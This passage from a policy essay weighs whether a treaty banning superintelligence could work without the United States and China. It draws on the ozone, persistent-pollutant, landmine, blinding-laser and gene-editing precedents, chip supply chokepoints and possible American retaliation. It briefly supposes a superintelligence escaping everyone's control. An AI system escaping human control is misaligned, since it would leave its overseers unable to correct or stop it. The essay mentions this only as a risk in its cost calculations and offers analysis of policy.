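The treaty led companies to many of the substitutes. Stephen Andersen, who worked on the problem at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), says in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* that most of the industry fought the deal until the signing. He hosted an event on alternatives in Montreal just beforehand, and the companies disclosed so little that it was "almost a joke". Once the treaty existed, they found they had more options than they had expected. Instead of waiting for DuPont's new solvent, electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or changed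 the process so that circuit boards needed no cleaning.

A substitute for superintelligence may be possible even though none is obvious today. But the chemical companies searched for substitutes because they were about to lose their main markets, and a ban without the United States or China would not put American or Chinese AI companies in that position.

The hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) that replaced many CFCs also destroy ozone, though more slowly, and governments accepted them only for a transition. The treaty still allows some CFC use where no substitute exists. DuPont has reported using CFCs, with approval, to make one of its products.

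### Why staying out stopped paying

The Montreal Protocol bans trade between members and non-members in CFCs and in products that contain them. Members never had to impose this ban, because the threat was enough. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett 2009) explains why non-members believed the threat. Sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them, so governments often back down. But members feared that CFC production would move to countries outside the treaty, so shutting out those countries' goods was in their own interest.

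Barrett (1999) points out that the fund made the threat fairer, because a poor country could no longer say that joining would cost it too much. When Russia warned that it would miss its obligations, the other members successfully used the same threat, mostly without stating it outright.

Under such a rule, each country that joins gives the others more reason to join. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 101 countries of equal size, and each gains 1 point from every country it can trade with in these goods. A country loses 30 points by switching away from CFCs, and members and outsiders can't trade these goods with each other.

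| Other countries already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −10 | 80 |
| 65 | 35 | 35 |
| 90 | 60 | 10 |

A country does better inside the treaty than outside only when there are more than 65 members, and every new member gives the next more reason to join. If a fund pays 20 of the 30 points, the tipping point falls from 65 to 55. Barrett (2022) adds that a new technology may get cheaper as more countries adopt it, which would lower the tipping point further.

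India, for example, had planned to expand its CFC industry and at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. By 1992 its potential export market was shrinking and the fund was offering to pay for the switch away from CFCs, so it joined.

The tipping point depends on how much of the market the treaty's members account for, so it mattered that the United States, Japan and the European Community took part from the start. If twenty small countries had threatened to trade only with one another, they would mostly have hurt themselves.

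Barrett does not think the protocol would be easy to copy. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable" because ozone loss harmed every country, replacing the chemicals cost little by comparison, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements. Critics give more weight to the companies' position. Political scientist Jessica Green argued in an interview with Inside Climate News that climate talks have failed mainly because fossil fuel companies expect to lose and fight accordingly.

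Barrett has also tested a method closer to stigma. He and the economist Astrid Dannenberg had players put poker chips into a common pot to avert a "catastrophe", without knowing exactly how many chips it would take. Players who went through a "name-and-shame" review of one another's pledges promised more than players who didn't, but gave barely more. This suggests that shame can raise what people promise much more than what they do, though a laboratory game leaves out parliaments, allies and most of the other channels in Bower's theory.

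### The chemical treaty without the United States

The 2001 Stockholm Convention restricts persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that last for years, travel long distances and build up in the fat of animals and people. The first twelve included the insecticide DDT and PCBs, oily compounds used in electrical equipment. The treaty now has 186 parties. The United States signed it in May 2001 but has never ratified it.

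American conduct nevertheless came close to meeting the treaty's requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (2013) notes that the United States already strictly regulated all twelve chemicals. Supporters of an AI treaty might take this as evidence that a great power will follow a norm without joining the treaty behind it.

The EPA banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and PCB production had ended worldwide by the 1980s, according to Environmental Health News' *Most of the world agreed on safe PCB waste disposal*. A treaty from 2001 cannot have caused either change, whether by stigma or by closing markets. Public alarm at home helped, especially after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* in 1962, but farmers could also buy other insecticides, and manufacturers could use other insulating fluids. Market access may matter more for chemicals that the parties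 have added since, because a company that sells worldwide has little reason to keep making something most countries forbid.

The United States has mostly not made the real changes the treaty would have required. American law has long exempted many chemicals that companies make only for export, and bills to carry out the treaty failed in one Congress after another. Hagen (2005), in *The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, argued that ratifying would restore American credibility on the environment. More than twenty years later, that argument has still not led to ratification.

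Members have also struggled to dispose of their existing PCBs. More than ten million tons of PCB material remain, and only 13% of the convention's members have disposed of theirs to the agreed standard. Manufacturers had substitutes to sell, so they stopped making PCBs before any treaty required it, but nobody has found a cheap way to clean up what is left.

In the dispute in Congress, industry and environmental groups broadly agreed on the chemicals already on the list, but disagreed about those that the parties might add later and about who in Washington would decide. A superintelligence ban would also need a way to tighten its limits as methods improved. MIRI's draft lets a technical body do this, subject to a veto by members of its council. American senators would probably object to that as well.

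### What could replace superintelligence

The MIRI draft expressly permits narrow uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. Its inspectors could also authorize some specialized training runs for medicine or safety. Aaron Scher, one of the drafters, explained in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that people could keep running existing models and doing small experiments, as long as nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. Developers could therefore have today's models, narrow scientific systems and slower development as substitutes. Whether these are good enough depends on what a state wants superintelligence for.

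Today's models are a fairly good economic substitute for a superintelligence while businesses are still learning to use them. The gap in economic output could become very large over a decade or two, because a superintelligence could in principle do almost any mental work and existing models cannot.

Much more money is also at stake than with CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put CFC sales at $2.7 billion a year in 1988, or roughly $7 billion in today's money. The five American companies that expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 would be spending about a hundred times that. Scher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion, but the size of a market and the price of a company are different measures.

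An AI company might still profit from a ban as DuPont did. If nobody could train a better model, the companies with the best models could keep selling them without paying to build successors. But DuPont was leaving a stagnant business for one with higher prices, whereas AI companies have raised money on the promise of much more capable systems. Their investors would probably see a freeze as a loss.

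For *scientific discovery*, narrow systems can do part of what a general system would do. A program that predicts protein shapes saves biologists years of work, and a government could pay for similar tools in materials, weather or drug design. These tools work best where researchers already know what question to ask and have plenty of data. Unlike a collection of narrow tools, a general system could also choose the questions, connect distant fields and plan the experiments. It is hard to judge how much this matters, because medicines still need clinical trials however quickly they are designed.

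*Slower development* could eventually deliver both services. Its main drawback is delay, which harms anyone who dies of a disease that faster research would have cured. Like HCFCs, it also has a milder form of the original fault. A country that improves its general models a little each year will still approach superintelligence unless it stops at some point, so this option works only as a transition while researchers learn to make such systems safe.

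### Advantage over a rival

None of these substitutes works for a state that wants superintelligence to stay ahead of a rival or avoid falling behind. In the invented figures below, a state gets 60 points of output and discovery from today's models and 100 from superintelligence. It gains another 80 points if only it has superintelligence and loses 80 if only its rival does. The last row assumes that excellent narrow systems raise the 60 points to 90. The table leaves out the risk of losing control.

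| What the state does | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Builds superintelligence | 180 | 100 |
| Holds back, with today's models | 60 | −20 |
| Holds back, with excellent narrow systems | 90 | 10 |

If its rival builds a superintelligence, a state that holds back and relies on today's models ends up 120 points worse off than if it had built one too. Better narrow systems recover 30 of those points. Most of the remaining 90-point loss comes from falling behind the rival, and a substitute could recover that part only by matching the rival's system, which would make it a superintelligence that the ban forbids.

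American CFC producers faced a small version of this problem in the 1970s, when they lost sales to European companies because the United States restricted sprays and Europe did not. DuPont later supported the treaty partly because American officials assured it that the Europeans would gain no advantage.

If both states hold back, neither is behind, and the 80 points no longer matter. Each gives up only the difference in output and discovery, which is 40 points with today's models and 10 with excellent narrow ones. A mutual ban beats a race if leaders expect accidents in a race to do more harm than this. If losing control does 1,000 points of harm, as in the earlier example, leaders would have to put its chance at about 4% to favor a ban with today's models, but only about 1% with the better substitutes. Good substitutes could therefore make a bargain between Washington and Beijing attractive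 to leaders who are only slightly worried.

The bargain would still be fragile. A state that cheated would get 180 points instead of 90, so each side would want to inspect the other. A freeze would also preserve any existing lead. If the United States had the better models when it began, China would be agreeing to stay second and might ask for something in return.

A superintelligence ban would be more likely to hold if everyone knew exactly where the danger began. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, shows that when countries know the threshold for a disaster, and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs, a treaty can hold without sanctions, because each country sees that dropping out may bring the disaster on itself. When the threshold is uncertain, this effect normally disappears, because a little cheating raises the chance of disaster only slightly, so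 every country is tempted to cheat a little.

Nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence. Scher compares this to driving towards a cliff in fog. A treaty can limit training to, say, 10^24 operations, but a government that went slightly over the limit would have no particular reason to expect a catastrophe.

### What other countries could offer

States without frontier AI could do a lot to improve the substitutes by paying for narrow scientific systems, sharing medical and weather data, and promising to buy the results. Such a programme would not need every country to join. Barrett gives the example of ITER, the fusion research project, whose members include the European Union, the United States, China and Russia. A similar project for scientific AI could give American and Chinese researchers something to join even while their governments refused a ban.

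Compensating the developers would be much harder. By 2009, nearly two decades after setting up the ozone fund, rich countries had paid just over $2.5 billion into it, and the money went to poorer countries. Under a superintelligence ban, the United States would give up more than almost anyone, and no group of middle powers could pay it enough to cover its loss. They might be able to make staying out more expensive by restricting trade, but that depends on what the developers need from them.

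Countries that are not developing superintelligence also cannot assure the United States or China that it won't fall behind the other, because that depends on what its rival does. Neutral countries could provide inspectors and a place to meet, as they have in other arms control agreements, but the inspectors could do little until both governments agreed to let them in.

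## Few developers, many suppliers: concentration and the leverage of other states

Countries without frontier AI cannot assure the United States that China will hold back, but some of them make things that both need. Most of the specialized machines, factories and materials behind advanced AI chips are in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A treaty whose members controlled enough *chokepoints*, meaning suppliers or stages of production that others cannot readily replace, could slow the developer states' AI projects even if nobody in those states felt the projects were disgraceful.

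### How much of frontier AI the ban would cover

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, with all other countries sharing the remaining 18%. The American share is growing. The United States took 78% of the new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

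Some of the 18% in other countries still depends on the United States, because American companies own many of the data centres there. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

A few developers use a large part of the world's AI computing power. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) imply that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. That is more than a third of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). All five are American or belong to American companies. China has only three of the sixty or so largest AI data centres, according to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026).

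Leading models are almost as concentrated. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Canada, France, Britain and Hong Kong with one each. South Korea's science ministry, which Brookings cites, gives later totals of 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea.

If every country except the United States and China joined a superintelligence ban on its first day, the treaty would have 191 of the UN's 193 members but cover at most 18% of AI computing power and eight of Stanford HAI's 89 notable models (9%). Its share of frontier development would be smaller still, because a model can be notable without being among the most capable. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's data, attributes nearly all the computing used to train frontier models to the United States and China. A real coalition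 would also have far fewer than 191 members, so it would initially cover almost none of the work it was meant to stop.

This is unlikely to change soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI computing power in 2031, and other countries outside the United States and China about 11%.

The mine ban started from a much better position. Roughly two thirds of the fifty or so countries that had ever produced anti-personnel mines joined it and closed their production lines, including Italy, once one of the world's largest exporters.

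Concentration makes a superintelligence ban easier in one respect. The landmine campaigners had to win over dozens of governments, each with its own army. If the United States and China signed a superintelligence ban, it would cover about 82% of the world's AI computing power. Much of that computing power is in a few dozen very large buildings, and a handful of companies would have to change their plans.

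The United States and China are critical states for a superintelligence ban, because without them new members add very little. When another mine producer joined the landmine ban, the world had one fewer source of mines, but if a fiftieth country without frontier AI joins a superintelligence ban, the leading projects carry on as before.

Britain is a partial exception. A British ban could disrupt Google DeepMind for a while, but Google could move the work from London to California.

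### The suppliers outside the two countries

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, but they depend on other countries to make them:

- *Lithography machines from the Netherlands.* ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Inside each machine, a laser hits tiny droplets of tin about fifty thousand times a second. The tin turns into a hot gas that gives off the ultraviolet light, and mirrors focus the light onto the silicon.
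- *Optics and lasers from Germany.* Zeiss makes the mirrors for these machines and Trumpf makes the lasers.
- *Materials and equipment from Japan.* Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about half of the world's silicon wafers, the discs on which factories build chips. Japanese companies also dominate the market for the light-sensitive coatings that the lithography machines expose.
- *Fabrication in Taiwan.* TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip. It has started production in the United States, but most of its advanced factories are still in Taiwan.
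- *Memory from South Korea.* High-bandwidth memory feeds data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung dominate the market along with the American company Micron.

These suppliers are especially powerful now because the industry has no spare capacity, so if a major supplier stopped selling, its customers could not simply buy elsewhere. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls chip production a binding constraint on how fast companies can add AI computing power. According to IFP, another Washington think tank, advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins them are all heavily oversubscribed, and some customers have offered to pay double the usual price.

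A refusal would still take time to hurt developers, because they would keep the chips they already have. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Combined with a roughly threefold yearly gain from better methods, this multiplies what developers can do with their hardware by about 10 in one year and 100 in two. If the supply of new chips stopped but methods kept improving at the same rate, the figures would be about 3 and 9. Developers would still be moving towards superintelligence, though much more slowly.

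China's experience under American-led export controls supports the same conclusion. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China an EUV machine, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips. These controls have hurt China's chip industry. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 that figure could be around 1% if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

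Yet Chinese companies released 30 notable models in 2025. They got some of their computing power from smugglers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s reached China illegally by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's total, though the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. If a country with a tenth of the world's AI computing power can keep competing under such controls, a country with 72% could probably do so for years, and it would also try to build replacements for its foreign suppliers in that time.

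China could respond to a coalition's embargo by withholding rare earths from the coalition's factories. It has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmakers need, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). But China would also have more to lose from a general breakdown in trade. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

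### Why suppliers would hesitate

The supplier states already have export-licensing laws, and the Dutch government has used its own to restrict what ASML sells to China. Using the same powers against the United States would be much harder.

American law is one reason. Under the foreign direct product rules, the US Commerce Department can control goods made in other countries if they depend on American technology, and Brookings notes that these rules cover some foreign chipmaking equipment. The rules let Washington forbid a Dutch company from making a sale, but not order it to make one. But ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. If the Netherlands refused to supply American customers, the American government could block the export of those light sources, and ASML might soon be unable to supply anybody. People who want superintelligence stopped might accept that outcome,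 but it would be a disaster for one of Europe's most valuable companies.

Security is probably a stronger reason. Taiwan relies on American weapons, and perhaps on American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion, so it is hard to imagine a Taiwanese president cutting off Nvidia. South Korea and Japan host tens of thousands of American troops, and the Netherlands and Germany depend on NATO. Taiwan is also not a UN member, so most treaties are closed to it, and it might only be able to promise to follow the ban's rules without joining.

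The United States has also been organizing the suppliers for its own purposes. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to make the AI supply chain more secure, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It isn't clear whether the department sent the letter. Its immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organization, but Brookings points out that the wording is broad enough to cover independent efforts by middle powers. A treaty that withheld chips from American companies would conflict directly with American expectations.

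Even people who want the middle powers to work together are wary of using chokepoints this way. Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their positions in the supply chain to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation with Washington. It wants them to use their combined strength to avoid becoming dependent, which is a much smaller goal than making the United States give up its most important industrial project.

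### A trade agreement among middle powers

The most detailed plan for applying pressure without the developer states is the middle-power agreement with trade penalties for outsiders. Its main purpose is to get those outsiders to join a system of inspections and limits like the one MIRI has designed.

Members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services, much as the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs. If a country went on to more dangerous research, the penalties would escalate from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to full economic isolation. The members would set the red lines and the penalty for each in advance, and would act together so that no single country faced all the retaliation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence.

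The drafters hope that each new member will add to the disadvantages of staying outside. Eventually the United States or China might see that it could turn the whole coalition against its rival by joining. The rival would then be almost completely isolated.

None of this would start until the members accounted for at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its population. The threshold protects the first countries to sign, because they can announce their support without immediately paying for it. But it measures size, and size is a poor guide to control over AI chips. The following shares are rough calculations from 2025 figures, with output at market exchange rates:

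| Coalition | World output | World population | In force? | Chokepoints it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Japan, South Korea, India | 27% | 25% | Yes | Lithography, optics, memory, Japanese materials |
| India, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, Brazil, Spain, Mexico, Australia, Indonesia | 22% | 29% | Yes | None of the main ones |
| Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | 11% | 4% | No | All of the main ones outside the United States and China |

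The EU, Japan and South Korea have enough output to bring the agreement into force, but they have only about 8% of the world's people, so they would need India or several other large developing countries to join. With India, they could stop deliveries of EUV machines and most high-bandwidth memory, although TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it has.

The ten countries in the second coalition pass both tests, narrowly on output and more easily on population. They could not withhold any of the main inputs to an AI chip. Their leverage would come from their markets, which American AI companies would not want to lose. France, Italy and Spain would have trouble using even that leverage, because the European Union largely controls their trade policy. The coalition could therefore start a trade conflict with Washington but would have few means of winning it.

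The five suppliers in the last row have far more power over AI chips than the other two groups, but they would fall well short of both thresholds. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by counting consumption of the chemicals themselves. A superintelligence treaty could avoid it by requiring, for example, that the Netherlands and at least two other named suppliers ratify before any penalties begin. That would give a few governments a veto, but the penalties would have little force without those governments.

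MIRI also thinks a treaty can work before every country has joined, but it has in mind a coalition led by the United States and China. In an essay on non-members, MIRI argues that if these two and their close allies took part, it would be "virtually impossible" for any outside country to produce the best AI hardware. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, and the coalition could watch for secret projects.

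That argument depends on the countries outside the coalition being weak. Those outside MIRI's coalition would have few chips and no means of making good ones. A middle-power coalition would leave out the countries that own most of the world's chips, design nearly all the best ones and have the largest armies. Supporters of a ban without the United States and China therefore cannot cite MIRI's essay to show that a partial coalition is enough.

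A middle-power treaty could still copy the "do-not-assist" rules in MIRI's draft, which bar member states' people and companies from funding, teaching or working on banned research anywhere in the world, and use them to require members' citizens to leave American frontier companies. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, but the country still has more of them than any other, and many grew up abroad. The companies might lose valuable people under such a rule, but it would be hard to enforce against engineers who were happy to stay in California and take American citizenship.

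### How Washington might retaliate

The International Criminal Court is the best precedent for how the United States treats members of a treaty it opposes. The court began work in 2002 without the United States as a member, but it can try Americans for crimes committed on a member's territory. In August 2002 Congress passed the American Service-Members' Protection Act, which cut off military aid to most members unless they promised not to hand Americans over to the court. The act also allowed the president to use force to free Americans held by the court.

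Washington then dealt with governments one at a time. In July 2003 it suspended military aid to 35 countries, and more than a hundred governments eventually signed agreements protecting Americans from the court, though some of them had never joined it. The agreements were a considerable success for American diplomacy, but they did not break up the treaty. No country left the court until 2017, when Burundi did so because of an inquiry into its own government. By 2008 Congress had dropped the aid restrictions, partly because American officers complained that China was gaining influence with Latin American armies.

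More recently the Trump administration has targeted the court's staff, sanctioning eleven judges and prosecutors by the end of 2025. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, said he had lost his accounts with American companies and had trouble with European banks, which did not want to risk breaking American rules. The court has continued to work, but his experience could deter people from serving on a similar body for AI.

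This record offers some comfort to supporters of a middle-power agreement, since most of the court's members stayed in the treaty. However, the 2002 law exempted Taiwan, NATO members such as the Netherlands and Germany, and other major allies such as Japan and South Korea. The United States had little reason to quarrel with these five over the court, but in a dispute over AI chips it would put pressure on them first.

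The members of the International Criminal Court also did very little harm to the American economy. A coalition that stopped deliveries of memory chips or lithography machines would threaten hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and Washington would probably respond much more forcefully than it did to the court. Brookings expects that even a moderate middle-power bloc could face tighter conditions on advanced chips and cloud services, tariffs on semiconductors, and pressure through security relationships.

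The United States can also withhold the AI models themselves. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. The order showed how quickly other countries could lose access, though it was not a response to any treaty. A coalition that had already banned imports of American AI services would have less to fear from such an order, but only because it had already given up that access.

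The plan counters retaliation mainly by having members act together and share the costs. One supporter of the agreement has conceded that the United States could still approach members separately and make leaving early attractive, and has suggested very heavy penalties for any that leave. But harsher penalties will deter more governments from joining.

### Free riders and the use of force

A country can stay outside the agreement, keep trading with everybody and still benefit if the members manage to prevent superintelligence. MIRI expects small countries to be especially reluctant to join early, because monitoring outsiders would cost them a lot relative to the size of their economies. In MIRI's plan, the United States and China would do much of this monitoring at the start, but a middle-power coalition would have to pay for it without them.

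A country is less tempted to stay out and leave the work to others if it is the only supplier. The Netherlands is the only source of EUV machines, so if it stayed out, sales would continue and its government could not rely on another country to stop them. If Canada stayed out, the coalition would lose only one of many customers for American AI. Memory chips are an intermediate case, because the American company Micron would take orders that SK Hynix and Samsung turned down but could not fill all of them soon.

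Some governments will also expect to gain more by backing one side. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a paper about an AI race without international coordination, calls this a "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with a superpower, hopes that it wins, and has no recourse if the winner then ignores its interests. Many governments may still prefer the wager to a trade war. Chatham House, the London think tank, describes how the United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to get access to advanced American models and a place in the US data centre network. Forethought, a research group, recommends that democratic middle powers use their leverage to help the United States beat China and get something in return, which would take them out of the coalition.

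If governments in a middle-power coalition banned imports of American AI services, their companies would lose useful tools and would constantly press for exceptions. Near-frontier Chinese models are also available as free downloads, which customs officers cannot stop.

The right of self-defence is the most dangerous part of the agreement, which would treat the most reckless AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. The UN Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and governments have long disagreed about how far this covers attacks that have not yet happened. Few governments would accept that training a computer model qualifies. Russia or Iran could also use the same argument to justify attacking an American data centre that they wanted to destroy for other reasons.

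The threat would be hard to believe in any case. The world's largest AI data centre is in Tennessee, and no group of middle powers could bomb it without risking war with a nuclear-armed superpower. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons too, but a government that threatened to use them over a training run would be risking its own destruction to enforce a limit that nobody can locate exactly. The attacks that MIRI's draft allows as a last resort would be a more credible threat, because the United States and China would help enforce the rules and most targets would be much weaker.

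How much risk could be justified depends partly on what superintelligence would do. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, includes an argument similar to James Fearon's that nuclear deterrents could survive a superintelligence, for example if states disconnected their nuclear command systems from outside networks. If that is right, middle powers have less reason to attack a project just to prevent one country from dominating the rest. Nuclear deterrents would not help, however, if the system escaped everyone's control.

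The force provisions could also keep the treaty from taking effect. A parliament willing to restrict chip exports might refuse to approve a treaty in which members claim a right to attack its closest ally. The drafters could omit these provisions and lose little, since the members with the most leverage are the least likely to use force against the United States.

### Trade pressure and stigma

A government that gives way because it cannot get memory chips has been coerced, and it may still think that building superintelligence is respectable. In the decision rule *S + T + R > V*, the middle-power agreement raises *T*, the trade and legal penalties, while a ban on the landmine model mainly raises *S*, the loss of standing. Evidence that stigma restrained some armies outside the mine treaty is therefore of little use in predicting whether a chip embargo would work. The agreement could succeed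 even if stigma never changed any government's mind.

Trade pressure could make the stigma more convincing. Washington would find condemnation harder to dismiss if the Netherlands or South Korea gave up some of its most valuable exports, because governments do not usually do that just for appearances. An embargo would also give American companies and members of Congress a practical reason to ask what the condemnation was about.

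Stigma could in turn help hold the coalition together. Dutch and Korean voters would be more likely to accept losing jobs to the embargo if they thought superintelligence was an outrage than if they saw the embargo as a bargaining tactic. Companies that broke the rules would risk their reputations as well as a fine. The mine ban did not depend on this kind of loyalty, because few of its members lost much money by joining.

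An American president could present an embargo by the treaty's members as foreign blackmail and make resisting it a matter of national pride, as Cuba's government did with the American embargo. An embargo on only one of the two countries would look like help for the other, and China already faces restrictions on chips and chipmaking machines that the United States does not. To convince others that they oppose superintelligence rather than a particular country, the members would have to offer the United States and China the same terms, including an end to penalties for either one if it accepted inspections.

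## Can something that does not yet exist be stigmatized?

Condemnation would cost the members of a ban far less than an embargo, but people need something to condemn. Mines had been maiming farmers and children for decades before anyone campaigned to outlaw them. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a treaty against it would be a *preventive ban*, a ban on something that does not exist yet or that armies do not yet use. Governments have adopted a few of these, but the successful ones had advantages that a superintelligence ban would lack.

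### What the mine campaigners had to work with

Landmines did not have a particularly bad reputation before the 1990s. Critics called them cowardly when armies began using them in the nineteenth century, but soldiers got used to them. Campaigners then stigmatized them in only about five years, so AI's present prestige does not rule out stigmatizing it too.

The mine campaigners could show people the victims. Doctors in field hospitals counted amputations, photographers took pictures of survivors, and some survivors spoke at conferences. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so it has no victims, and in the most pessimistic forecasts it would leave no survivors to testify. Campaigners can point to people harmed by existing AI, such as workers who lost their jobs or women whose faces appeared in fake pornography, but those cases stigmatize today's AI, most of which would stay legal under a superintelligence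 ban.

Landmine campaigners also had an object that anyone could recognize and a politician could hold up in parliament, whereas a superintelligence would probably run on racks of chips in a data centre that looked like any other. Most people's picture of dangerous AI comes from films, which makes it vivid but also easy to dismiss as science fiction.

It is also easy to tell whether an army has laid mines. Nuclear weapons are stigmatized mainly for their use, which is just as easy to recognize. Supporters of a superintelligence ban think building the system is already dangerous, so they have to draw the line somewhere in its development. Companies work toward superintelligence by training one general model after another, and they do not know exactly what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. Suppose a company trains ten models and the tenth turns out to be superintelligent.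 One could say it began developing superintelligence when it started the tenth model, when it started the first, or when its chief executive announced the goal.

A treaty could define the banned work by a company's intent. Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, but it could easily change the name and continue the same work. A treaty could instead limit the computing used in training, as MIRI's draft does. Inspectors could check that, but few people will feel disgust at a company for using 1.1 × 10^24 operations instead of 0.9 × 10^24. The landmine ban drew a single line that the public cared about, as stigma requires, and that somebody could measure, as inspection requires.

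Finally, landmine campaigners could hold armies to the law of war, whereas a superintelligence ban has little law to build on. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, credits this method for the mine and cluster munition bans, and rejects the view that governments only ban useless weapons. The nearest equivalent for superintelligence may be AI companies' published safety policies. Critics can hold a company to its policy, but unlike an army bound by the Geneva Conventions, the company can rewrite the rules it is held to.

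### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, states meeting in Vienna banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. About thirty countries had taken a military interest in lasers, but no army had used blinding weapons widely. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the United States, Russia and China have all joined it. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit humanitarian worker writing on the Red Cross's blog, cites the ban as proof that states can act before a weapon enters their arsenals.

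An earlier attempt to restrict blinding lasers failed in the 1970s. Diplomats discussed them as one of several "future weapons", and lasers seemed less urgent than napalm, which had recently burned people in Vietnam. Sweden and Switzerland took up the issue again in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991 the Red Cross held four meetings at which experts explained what such a laser would do to an eye and how a blinded soldier would live afterwards. Campaigners could turn people against a weapon they had never seen because people could already imagine going blind and dreaded it.

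A familiar injury is hard to find for superintelligence, since nobody has experienced human extinction. Feeling less than human may come closer to one. In August 2026 message tests, Engagious (2026) found that Americans responded much better to the argument that AI is dehumanizing than to the claim that it makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves. But dehumanization is a complaint about chatbots as much as about superintelligence.

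The laser ban is also a poor precedent for a treaty without the great powers. The United States first opposed it, then adopted its own policy against the weapons and became a leading supporter. It also got the narrow wording it wanted, which left most military lasers legal. The Red Cross mostly persuaded officials with expert evidence instead of shaming them in public. Armies also saw little need for blinding lasers because they could already shoot the enemies the lasers would blind.

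A preventive ban on a new weapon did not hold when the weapon became more useful. In 1899 Germany, France and other powers renounced shells designed only to spread poisonous gas, which no army was then using. In 1915, with the Western Front deadlocked, Germany released chlorine at Ypres. It used cylinders rather than shells, so it could claim to have kept its word.

### Gene-edited babies

Medicine provides the best example of a country doing roughly what a preventive treaty demanded without joining it. The 1997 Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on human rights and biomedicine, forbids any attempt to change the genes that a person's descendants will inherit. At the time, nobody could reliably edit an embryo. About thirty European countries have joined, but the United States, China, Britain and Germany have not.

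In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that helps HIV enter human cells. More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a letter calling the experiment crazy. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

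The Oviedo Convention probably had little direct influence on China's response to He Jiankui. The court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, and Chinese health rules had prohibited such work since 2003. Scientists' own standards probably mattered more. In 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped to organize an international summit, whose organizers said it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until the work was safe and society broadly agreed to it. His experiment therefore embarrassed a Chinese institution that had helped to set the standard. This looks like rhetorical entrapment through scientific academies rather than through a treaty.

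The convention may have helped shape what scientists everywhere thought was acceptable, though it is hard to say how much. The United States reached a similar result through domestic law. Since 2015, Congress has used a clause in each annual budget to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve edited embryos.

China also gave up little by punishing He. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics can already wash an infected man's sperm so that he does not pass on the virus. His team was small, and the government did not depend on its work. Beijing treats leading AI developers differently. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited the founder of DeepSeek to a meeting with the country's most prominent entrepreneurs.

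Even the norm against editing embryos may be weakening. In 2025 several American start-ups said they would research embryo editing, and investors funded them.

### Autonomous weapons
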